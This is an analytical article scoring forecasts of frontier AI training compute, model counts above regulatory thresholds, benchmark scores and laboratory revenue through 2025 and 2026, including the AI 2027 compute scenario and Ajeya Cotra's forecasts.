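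Epoch AI's test on past data was stricter than Kumar and Manning's, although it used a simplified version of the model. With data up to 2022, its predictions of how many new AI models would pass each of four thresholds in 2024 were off by five on average. With data only up to 2019, they were off by 8.5. As in Kumar and Manning's model, the division of compute among model sizes had a large effect. Epoch AI found that using the pattern from one unusual year instead of another could double or halve the predicted count, while hardware efficiency made little difference.

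### "7-10 GPT-4 level models"

Forecasters can also predict how many models there will be without considering compute. In March 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of large language models, posted seven predictions for the year, including "7-10 GPT-4 level models". At the end of the year, he judged all seven "pretty much right on the money" in *Review of past predictions*, with OpenAI's o3 as a possible exception.

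Whether Marcus's forecast was right depends on what "GPT-4 level" means. The largest count comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers. By the end of 2024 it ranked 70 models from 18 organisations above the original GPT-4, according to simonw's *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*. Many of the 70 were versions of the same model, but counting only one per organisation still gives 18, well above Marcus's range.

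Counts based on training compute are lower. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists 15 language models from 2024, made by 11 companies. Probably only eight of them took at least as much compute as GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would make Marcus's prediction right. But most people would take "GPT-4 level" to describe what a model can do, and better algorithms had greatly reduced the compute needed to reach that level. By that definition, the prediction was far too low. It was right about the direction, since at the end of 2023 no other laboratory had produced anything better than GPT-4.

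A compute budget would not necessarily have given a better answer in early 2024. Suppose a forecaster had multiplied the 2023 total by 4.1. If the largest model had kept its 37 percent share, the formula would have given eight new models above 10²⁵ FLOP, inside Marcus's range. If the largest model's share had been 10 percent, it would have given 17, which matches Epoch AI's list when the two video models from 2024 are included. To arrive at 17, the forecaster would have needed to know that many more companies were about to train large models, which could not be inferred from the total alone.

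### The count so far

Epoch AI's list has 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI could not rule out another 22. A copy from November 2026 included no models released after mid-2025, so it can't show whether the forecasts for 2025 or 2026 were right. It is consistent with Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 45 models by the end of 2025. Twelve of the 33 were released in the first half of that year, and another 12 in the second half would have brought the total to 45.

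The evidence on 10²⁶ FLOP looks worse for both teams. Rahman, Owen and You said in an earlier article, *Tracking large-scale AI models* (2024), that the top models would pass that level in 2024 if compute kept growing fourfold a year. The first known model to do so was Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI has since placed two others above that level, Claude Opus 4 (a speculative estimate) and Grok 4.

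| Forecast | Predicted | Found so far |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus, GPT-4-level models in 2024 | 7–10 | 8, 15 or 70, depending on the definition |
| Kumar and Manning, above 10²⁵ by the end of 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 33 by mid-2025, and 22 more possible |
| Kumar and Manning, above 10²⁶ by the end of 2025 | 7 (3–11) | 3, one of them speculative |
| Epoch AI, above 10²⁶ by the end of 2025 | 10 | 3, one of them speculative |
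| Kumar and Manning, above 10²⁶ by the end of 2026 | 24 (12–38) | No usable count |
| Epoch AI, above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 | 30 (10–80) | No usable count |

Part of the shortfall may be real. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the large companies put much of their compute into experiments and more efficient training methods. But a lack of chips can't be the reason, because a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes only about 15,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days, under the same assumptions as for Hyperion. Even SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five leading laboratories, had about 40 times as many at the end of 2025. The true number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP is therefore probably well above three by now, but nobody outside the laboratories can tell whether it is closer to 12 or 38.

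### Estimating compute that companies do not disclose

Because companies disclose so little, Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. It rates 14 as low-precision and 10, including those for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as speculative. For some of the speculative ones, it gives no figure and infers from the model's quality and the company's resources that training must have passed the threshold.

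Where it can, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, using the relationship between the two in models whose compute is known. It tested this method by hiding known compute figures and estimating them, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size can easily put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. For example, Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but its scores suggested 1.5 × 10²⁵. The method also fails for reasoning models, because they get better scores by using more compute while they answer.

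These problems affect the forecasts as well as the scoring. If companies stop disclosing compute, a database of known models will show fewer large models and a smaller total, and a forecaster who extrapolates from it will mistake the lack of disclosure for a slowdown. Epoch AI's data show a similar pattern. The number of notable models with known compute has fallen slightly since 2021, and Epoch AI attributed most of the fall to gaps and delays in reporting.

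### Which models the law counts

Even a perfect list of large models would differ from the list of models the AI Act covers. The Act covers only general-purpose models, which may exclude Sora and the two Veo video models on Epoch AI's list. It also excludes models that companies offer only outside Europe, but Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that it may cover some models that companies use only internally. Neither forecast includes these internal models.

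How variants are counted could matter more. Epoch AI counts a base model and everything built on it as one model. Under the guidelines it cites for the AI Act, a modified model counts as a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Outsiders can rarely check whether it did. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found the training summary that the Act requires for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna but none for GPT 5.6 Sol. It couldn't tell whether OpenAI had broken the rule, because Sol might be a variant of Luna.

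Models that were on the market before August 2025 also get a transitional period, which covers the 33 released models on Epoch AI's list. Kumar and Manning forecast 77 models for the end of 2026, so about 44 would be newer, or slightly more than one for each member of the evaluation unit. Since providers have to notify the Commission, it should eventually have a better count than any outside researcher.

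Raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP would postpone the work by about two years. Kumar and Manning forecast 81 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, about as many as they forecast above 10²⁵ by the end of 2026.

They also consider a threshold that moves with the largest model. Their median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year will be within a factor of ten of the largest, with the number almost constant through 2028. In the formula, *M* divided by this threshold is always 10, so growth in total compute has no effect on the count. The forecast falls within the range recommended by Erben and colleagues, who suggest using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. But a moving threshold would be hard to apply while companies keep their training compute secret, because a developer couldn't tell whether its own model was within a factor of ten of a rival's.

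## From world computing capacity to a single model: GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and after

The number of models above a legal threshold depends heavily on how developers divide their compute, and the training compute of a single model depends on it even more. A top-down forecaster starts with the world's chips, then has to estimate one laboratory's share, how much of that share goes to research, and how much of the research compute goes to a single final training run. Laboratories rarely publish these fractions, and some can change within months. OpenAI spent much more on research in 2025 than in 2024, yet GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which had come out six months earlier.

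### From 16 million chips to one training run

Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. OpenAI used about 1.74 million of them, or 10 to 15 percent, and about half of its compute went to research.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) provides the next share. It compares three companies' spending on research compute with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models. Two of the companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are smaller Chinese firms that disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

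| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

OpenAI's 9.6 percent comes to about $480 million, spread over several models. GPT-4.5 probably cost around $400 million, so the largest run took about 80 percent of the money for final runs. Multiplying the shares gives:

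| Stage | Share of the stage above | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Running worldwide | – | 16 million |
| Used by OpenAI | 10.9% | 1.74 million |
| Research | 50% | 870,000 |
| All final training runs | 9.6% | 84,000 |
| Largest final run | 80% | 67,000 |

The largest run therefore gets about 0.4 percent of the world's running chips, or 67,000 H100-equivalents, averaged over a year. In practice a laboratory uses more chips for a shorter time, and 245,000 would do the same work in 100 days. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 percent of that speed, the run would use about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, compared with 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4. In 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise, the same chips could do roughly twice as many operations.

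The calculation combines OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 with a final-run share from 2024, so it assumes that the share stayed the same.

### How uncertainty in each share widens the answer

Changing one share at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Assumption | H100-equivalents for the largest run |
|---|---|
| As above | 67,000 |
| Research gets 74% of OpenAI's compute, as in 2024 | 99,000 |
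| Final runs get 12.3% of research compute, as at Z.ai | 86,000 |
| Final runs get 22.6% of research compute, as at MiniMax | 157,000 |
| The largest run gets 40% of the compute for final runs | 33,000 |

The 40 percent in the last row is roughly the share of MiniMax's final training compute that went to its video model Hailuo 02. Combining the three highest shares gives 233,000 H100-equivalents, seven times the lowest figure in the table.

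Uncertainty about the world's stock doesn't affect this estimate of OpenAI's capacity, because Epoch AI derived OpenAI's share from the company's power supply. A smaller stock means a larger share. Multiplying 10 percent by 12 million and 15 percent by 16 million would therefore give a range of 1.2 million to 2.4 million H100-equivalents, which is wider than the evidence about OpenAI's power supply supports.

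Deciding which chips count as OpenAI's can lead to a similar error. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and Epoch AI estimates that including the chips it uses for this would raise OpenAI's total by around 25 percent. None of those chips are used for OpenAI's research, so including them would lower the research share and leave the size of the largest training run unchanged.

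When the errors in a chain are unrelated, they partly cancel, much as they do in a sum. Epoch AI estimated the cost of GPT-4.5 from three uncertain quantities, each with a one-in-ten chance of being below the low figure and a one-in-ten chance of being above the high one:

| Quantity | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 | 2.5 |
| Length of the run | 90 days | 165 days | 1.8 |
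| Price of an H100 for an hour | $1.50 | $3.00 | 2.0 |

Multiplying the three low figures gives $130 million, and multiplying the three high ones gives $1.2 billion, about nine times as much. But if the errors are independent, the chance that all three quantities are below their low figures is one in a thousand. If each ratio of high to low is *r*, the ratio for the product is approximately:

*ratio for the product = exp(√((ln r₁)² + (ln r₂)² + (ln r₃)²))*

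This gives 3.7, so there is an 80 percent chance that the cost is between about $205 million and $750 million. With the same chips and dates, the training run would take about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP if the chips ran at 40 percent of the H100's 16-bit speed.

Final runs' share of spending also differs from their share of operations. Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less fully than final runs do, because researchers wait between runs, fix bugs and restart failed jobs. If final runs achieved 40 percent of the chips' rated speed and everything else achieved 20 percent, final runs that took 9.6 percent of the spending would account for about 17.5 percent of the operations.

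Applying OpenAI's final-run share to Google or Anthropic is a guess, because three companies are too few to establish a rule for how the share varies. One possible rule is that companies behind the leaders have a larger share, since they can copy what worked for others and so need fewer experiments. MiniMax fits this idea, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Without its Hailuo video models, MiniMax's share would also be about 12 percent, with a 90 percent range of 6 to 24 percent.

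### Why GPT-5 was smaller than the budget suggested

Each full generation of OpenAI's GPT models before GPT-5 used about 100 times the training compute of the one before. If that pattern had continued, GPT-5 would have used 10²⁷ FLOP or more. A forecaster could also have started from the research budget. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. If the largest run had kept its share of that spending, and each dollar had bought 30 percent more compute, GPT-5 would have used about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 2.3 times as much as GPT-4.5.

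Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. If so, its final training run cost at most about $400 million, and the largest run's share of research spending fell from about 8 percent to less than 4.5 percent. The total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably still higher than for GPT-4.5. The forecast from the budget would have correctly predicted that total spending would rise, but wrongly predicted a larger final run.

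The share fell because OpenAI found a way to improve its models with less compute. In pre-training, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In post-training, developers adapt it to be useful, for example by rewarding correct answers to problems. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed ways to teach models to reason through a problem before answering, which made extra post-training much more valuable.

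Epoch AI estimates that these methods could cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without making the model worse. In its example, a developer spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance with only $20 million of pre-training and the same post-training budget. The saving depends on the benchmark, and the experiments needed to develop the methods also cost money.

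OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the data and the compute for experiments at that scale. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, so waiting would have hurt OpenAI.

A forecaster using a compute budget could at least have ruled out the run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs (the processors used for AI) at the start of 2025 and would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for such a run. At 40 percent of rated speed, a 90-day run of that size would need about 325,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, or half as many in 8-bit. He said that tying up around half of the company's chips for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI also needed them to serve users and run experiments. A forecaster who checked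 the hundredfold pattern against the number of chips would therefore have rejected it, but would have had no reason to expect a smaller run than GPT-4.5's.

The largest model may also not be the best one. Epoch AI found that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release used less than three times its training compute, while the largest runs were growing about fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat its rivals. A good forecast of the largest run would have been far above the training compute of the models most people were using.

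### The prediction for GPT-6

In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at a hundredth of the size of pre-training would match it in eight months. After that, each further increase would take about as much compute as scaling up the whole run, so the gains available for little extra compute would soon end. OpenAI was also adding chips quickly, which made a larger run more feasible.

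Epoch AI also gave reasons it might be wrong. Developers could run short of good text for pre-training or suitable problems for post-training. The meaning of "training compute" was also becoming less clear, because a large model can generate training data for a smaller one, and it is debatable whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company said the training run was its largest ever and used over 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If that is accurate, the prediction was right, since the run must have been larger than GPT-4.5's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits large investments in both pre-training and reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training.

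OpenAI has not disclosed how many FLOP the run used, but the hardware gives a rough estimate. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*, Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the chips were from its Grace Blackwell generation. Each is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so 100,000 of them are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s. This is close to the estimate from the chain of shares, which was 245,000 H100s for 100 days. The match is partly luck, because OpenAI's total compute was growing throughout 2026 and the length of the run is uncertain.

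At 40 percent of 16-bit speed, the run would have taken about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP if it lasted 100 days. *GPT 6*, a page that tracks the model, estimates that pre-training ran from about January to July, which would raise the total to about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. You had told Transformer in 2025 that he didn't expect a new pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027, so the first such run may have come slightly earlier than he expected.

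Even someone who knew the size of the training run could not have predicted how far ahead it would put OpenAI. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index of overall capability, compared with 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which was still ahead on programming.

### Release dates and the model OpenAI shelved

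A budget is even less useful for predicting when a model will come out. Many people expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023, but it arrived 21 months later. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an earlier attempt at it. In that case, OpenAI trained a very large model roughly when its compute would have suggested, but decided the result wasn't good enough to be called GPT-5.

Leaks about GPT-6 were closer, though still unreliable. A day after OpenAI suspended the release of Astra, *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, repeated a claim that the model would come out in August 2026. The claim was off by only a few days. The same article described Doug as the code name of a separate, larger model due by November, whereas *GPT 6* lists it as the internal name of GPT-6 itself. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin,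 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the release had taken longer than hoped.

The next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October. It would have appeared in ChatGPT and in OpenAI's programming tool Codex, and could do more complex tasks with less help, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release it, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The problem was alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November, and the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it second among all models (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence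 Index*, 2026).

No forecast of chips, electricity or spending could have predicted that decision, because OpenAI had the compute and had already trained the model. A list of planned releases would also have been wrong, since it included GPT-6.1. The decision also changes how the compute is classified. Denain and Wu count only the final runs of released models, so by their definition the compute for GPT-6.1 belongs with experiments and other research, even though OpenAI used the same chips for the same purpose as it would have for a release.

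A broader question would have been easier to answer. Someone who predicted in early September that OpenAI would release a successor to GPT-6 Astra by the end of the year was right, even though GPT-6.1 did not come out in October. A company with several models in development can replace one that fails, so a single test result affects the date of its next flagship less than the date of a named model.

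Prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability, can at least express the chance of a delay or cancellation. But traders depend on much the same leaks and announcements as everyone else, and the wording of the bet matters. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra went only to business customers in one OpenAI programme, with paying ChatGPT users due to get it later, so a bet on a "release" in early September could reasonably have been settled either way. Judging a market's accuracy also requires many forecasts, because events correctly given a 70 percent chance should still fail to happen about three times in ten.

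### How far a laboratory's share can rise

In the past few years, leading laboratories could increase their computing capacity faster than the world's stock of chips grew because they started with a small share of it. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because its chips also improved, its compute grew about fourfold a year.

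If a group of laboratories starts with share *s*₀ and grows by a factor *g* each year while the world grows by a factor *w*, its share after *t* years is:

*share = s₀ × (g ÷ w)ᵗ*

In Epoch AI's example of two laboratories that start with 20 percent, *g* is 4 and *w* is 3, so their share rises by a third each year. The first row of the table gives the result, and the other rows show how sensitive the dates are to the assumptions:

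| Laboratories | Starting share | Their growth | World growth | Years to 40% | Years to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 20% | 4× | 3× | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Two | 20% | 4× | 2.5× | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Two | 20% | 3.5× | 3× | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| Five | 45% | 4× | 3× | Already there | 2.0 |

The last row uses a roughly mid-range estimate of the five leading laboratories' combined share at the end of 2025. If all five kept growing fourfold, they would use up the available computing capacity much sooner than two would.

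There were already signs of competition for chips in 2026. Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal shifted compute from SpaceXAI to Anthropic without increasing the world's total. By the time Epoch AI wrote in May, GPU rental prices had also risen about 30 percent that year.

Once the leading laboratories use most of the world's chips, their compute can keep growing fourfold a year only if the world's total does. Chips become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so buying four times as much computing power each year would mean roughly tripling spending. AI capital spending would have to rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $3 trillion in 2028 and more than $9 trillion in 2029, about a quarter of American GDP. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun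 to speed up the economy dramatically. Otherwise, the leading laboratories' compute would have to grow more slowly.

Slower growth in compute would slow progress only to the extent that progress depends on it, and Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a sudden stop. The stock of computing capacity keeps growing for years even if spending stays flat. Suppose the stock has just tripled in a year, so two-thirds of it is new. If companies spend the same amount each year, every dollar buys 30 percent more compute than the year before, and no chips wear out, the stock will grow by 87 percent in the first year, 60 percent in the second and 49 percent in the third. Researchers can also find better methods with a fixed amount of compute, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

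A laboratory could also give more of its compute to one run. In the chain above, the largest run gets under 4 percent of OpenAI's compute. Raising that to 30 percent would make the run eight times as large, the same increase as a year and a half of growth at fourfold per year. The company could do this only once, and it would have fewer chips for users and experiments.

Longer runs are a more limited option, because past a certain length a developer does better to start later with better chips and methods. According to Epoch AI, longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and an end to this trend could slow that growth after 2027 unless laboratories compensate by using more chips at once.

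### Scoring the AI 2027 compute forecast

AI 2027's compute forecast, from April 2025, used the same chain of shares, so each link can be checked. The forecast assumed, for illustration, that OpenAI would be the leading company.

| Quantity | AI 2027 forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock at the end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 18 million | 20 million sold, 12–16 million running |
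| Growth of the world stock in 2025 | 2.1× | About 3× |
| Leading company's share in late 2025 | 9% | 10–15% of running chips |
| OpenAI's average compute in 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 1 million | 0.9–1 million |
| OpenAI's spending on compute in 2025 | $12.5 billion or $16 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Largest run finished by May 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP | About 2.6 × 10²⁶ (GPT-4.5) |
| Largest run finished by February 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4, the largest known) |

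The forecasts of the world's computing stock and OpenAI's compute were very good, though the first was partly lucky. AI 2027 put the stock at 8.5 million at the end of 2024, while Epoch AI's figures imply about 6.7 million, but it then underestimated growth, and the two errors canceled. The estimate of OpenAI's average compute assumes steady growth during the year. The forecast has two figures for OpenAI's spending in 2025 because its sections on compute use and costs give different ones.

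The forecasts of training runs were much worse. By February 2026 the largest known run was an eighth of the size AI 2027 expected. Nearly all of this error came from the last step of the calculation. AI 2027 assumed that the leading company would devote 40 percent of its compute to training runs, one large run at a time. The shares from Denain and Wu imply about 3.8 percent for the largest final run. Using that figure and changing nothing else reduces the forecast for February 2026 from 4 × 10²⁷ to 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is fairly close to the compute used to train Grok 4.

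The 40 percent figure was plausible, since OpenAI's reported spending in 2024 included $3 billion for "training" out of about $6.8 billion for all compute, or 44 percent. But only about $480 million of the total paid for the final training runs of released models, and much of the rest probably went to trial runs and unreleased models. A forecaster who assumes that a company's whole training budget goes to the next model's training run will overestimate the compute used for that model several times over. Kumar and Manning's count of large models also assumes that 40 percent of compute goes to training released models, but it applies that share to the whole world's compute.

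AI 2027 described its sections on chip production and on companies' shares of compute as informed forecasts, but its section on how a company would use its compute as "a best guess". The first two sections proved more accurate than the third.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario. It found compute growth mostly on pace, with the largest training run as a possible exception. Its best guess in early 2026 was that no leading company had done a larger training run than GPT-4.5's, but it stressed that secrecy made one hard to rule out. That guess is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, unless GPT-4.5 was near the top of its estimated range or the project did not consider SpaceXAI a leading company.

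The forecast's remaining figures include a world stock of 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. If the running stock grows 2.5-fold a year from 16 million, it will match both figures exactly. If it triples each year, it will reach 48 million and then 144 million. The forecast for spending is already too low. It put OpenAI's compute spending in 2026 at $30 billion or $40 billion, but the company's president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would be $50 billion.

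The next training run in the scenario, at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, would be more than ten times the size of GPT-6 Astra's. It is due to finish in March 2027 and will almost certainly be late. According to PC Gamer, OpenAI plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for whatever comes next. If they are as fast as the current ones, they would need about 19 months for such a run in 16-bit arithmetic, or about half that in 8-bit. A single site should be able to do it faster by the end of 2027. *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) forecasts that Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin will have enough capacity by then for more than 225 runs the size of GPT-4's each month. The site could complete the 2027 run in a little over four months if Microsoft and its customers were willing to use it for nothing else.

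## Predicting benchmark scores and revenue: separate questions or one trend

The size of GPT-6 Astra's training run was about what one would have predicted from OpenAI's chips, but nobody could tell from that size how well the model would do on a particular test or how much customers would pay for it. Most forecasters predict such results directly, one company or one benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) at a time. A top-down forecaster predicts a single measure of general ability and works out each benchmark score from it. There are now enough results for 2025 and 2026 to compare the two methods.

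### The AI Digest survey for 2025

At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, asked people to forecast 11 results for 2025. Most of the 421 respondents came through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI reports that 73 percent had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was unusually bullish.

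| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score before the survey | Median forecast | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Problems from hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

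The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. o3 raised the best score from 2 to 24 percent, so people who answered after the announcement had a much easier question. The RE-Bench result is also uncertain, because it covers only five of the seven tasks and nobody had tested some of the newest models.

The largest miss was on Cybench. The organisers told respondents that the best score so far was 35 percent, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45 percent for OpenAI's o1, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. Some respondents also thought that laboratories would avoid publishing high scores because these might suggest that their models were good at cyberattacks.

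The forecast for SWE-Bench Verified was too high. Respondents correctly argued that laboratories were working hard to improve their scores on it. But only 87 percent of the problems have been solved by at least one of the models Epoch AI has run, so a score of 88 percent would have required a single model to do slightly better than all of them combined.

The four percentage forecasts missed by 10 points on average. One of them was too high, which partly canceled the other errors, so their average was only 7 points too low.

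The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the danger from its models. The median probabilities were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for models acting autonomously and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The chance of that would have been 12 percent if the ratings were independent, but a general improvement in the models could raise them all together. A forecaster can therefore give a reasonable probability for each rating and still badly misjudge the combination by treating them as independent.

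### Two errors in the revenue forecast

Respondents did worst on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (December's revenue multiplied by 12) was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure. The survey put revenue at $4.7 billion, using OpenAI's figure for August 2024, but by the end of that year the true total was about $6.4 billion. The rest came from the growth rate. A forecast of $16 billion implies 3.4-fold growth from $4.7 billion, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold from $6.4 billion. Each error alone would have made the forecast too low by a factor of about 1.4, and together they made it too low by a factor of 1.9.

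Epoch AI attributes more of the underestimate to respondents' growth assumptions, because many wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple each year. Even tripling from the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion. But respondents overestimated another of AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6 percent did.

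Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, made the same mistake. She reports on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she forecast revenue of about $17 billion and was too optimistic about almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. She registered her forecasts a week before the o3 announcement.

### One index for many benchmarks

A single benchmark is a poor basis for a long forecast because it stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a method it developed with researchers from Google DeepMind. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* describes the method, which uses models that have taken several of the same tests to place easy and hard benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and these two scores fix the scale for all the others.

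An S-shaped curve then converts the index into an expected score on each benchmark:

*score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (index − b)))*

Here *b* is the index value at which a model scores 50 percent, and *a* is how steeply scores rise around that point. A forecaster needs to predict only the index and can then use each benchmark's curve to calculate the score on it.

Cotra did this in January 2026. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 154, and the index had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so she forecast 169 for the end of 2026. A score of 169 corresponded to about 85 percent on FrontierMath's first three tiers, which were the whole benchmark until Epoch AI added a harder fourth tier. She expected the actual FrontierMath score to be nearer 80 percent because progress usually slows close to the maximum.

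The index is a total only in a loose sense, because a model can improve at mathematics without getting worse at programming, whereas a chip that one laboratory uses is unavailable to another. The index therefore acts as a shared trend for the benchmarks and doesn't constrain them as a budget would.

Epoch AI's index can still show when two forecasts disagree. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of programming task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes in half of its attempts. At the index's launch, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. Cotra's forecast of a 15-point gain therefore implied three doublings, from 4 hours 49 minutes to about 39 hours, but her separate forecast for the time horizon was 24 hours. By early March she considered 24 hours clearly too low, so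 checking that forecast against the index would have moved it in the right direction.

### How Cotra's 2026 forecasts are doing

Most of Cotra's measurable forecasts for the end of 2026 were already too low by November:

| Quantity | At the time of the forecast | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | 174 (late November) |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1 to 3 | 41% | 80–85% | 94% (September) |
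| Annualized revenue of three laboratories | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | About $151 billion for two of them |

The index and revenue figures come from Parekh's *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026), which gives Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models a "model score" of 174 each. Judging by the scale, this is almost certainly Epoch AI's index. If so, the index had risen 20 points instead of 15, with a month still to go. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index whenever it adds data, so revisions could explain a small part of the difference.

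Cotra described her revenue forecast of $110 billion as roughly a fivefold increase, but it is only 3.6 times $30.5 billion. A fivefold increase would have given about $152 billion, almost exactly the latest figure. She gave a 60 percent chance that revenue would fall between $60 billion and $300 billion, and the outcome will probably be well inside that range.

FrontierMath shows how far a single benchmark can depart from the index. A rough curve through scores of 41 percent at an index value of 154 and 85 percent at 169 has *a* of about 0.14 and *b* of about 157. In September, when GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, this curve would have predicted 79 percent, but the best score was already 94 percent. Even a perfect forecast of the index would have underestimated how quickly models were improving at mathematics.

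*Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) describes a similar spread across ten tasks that Cotra had also made predictions about. By August, AI was well ahead of her expectations in mathematics, and several systems had got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Video and logistics were roughly on schedule, but no AI was close to organizing a wedding for 100 guests. She judged that, overall, milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted. She had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which probably favored AI.

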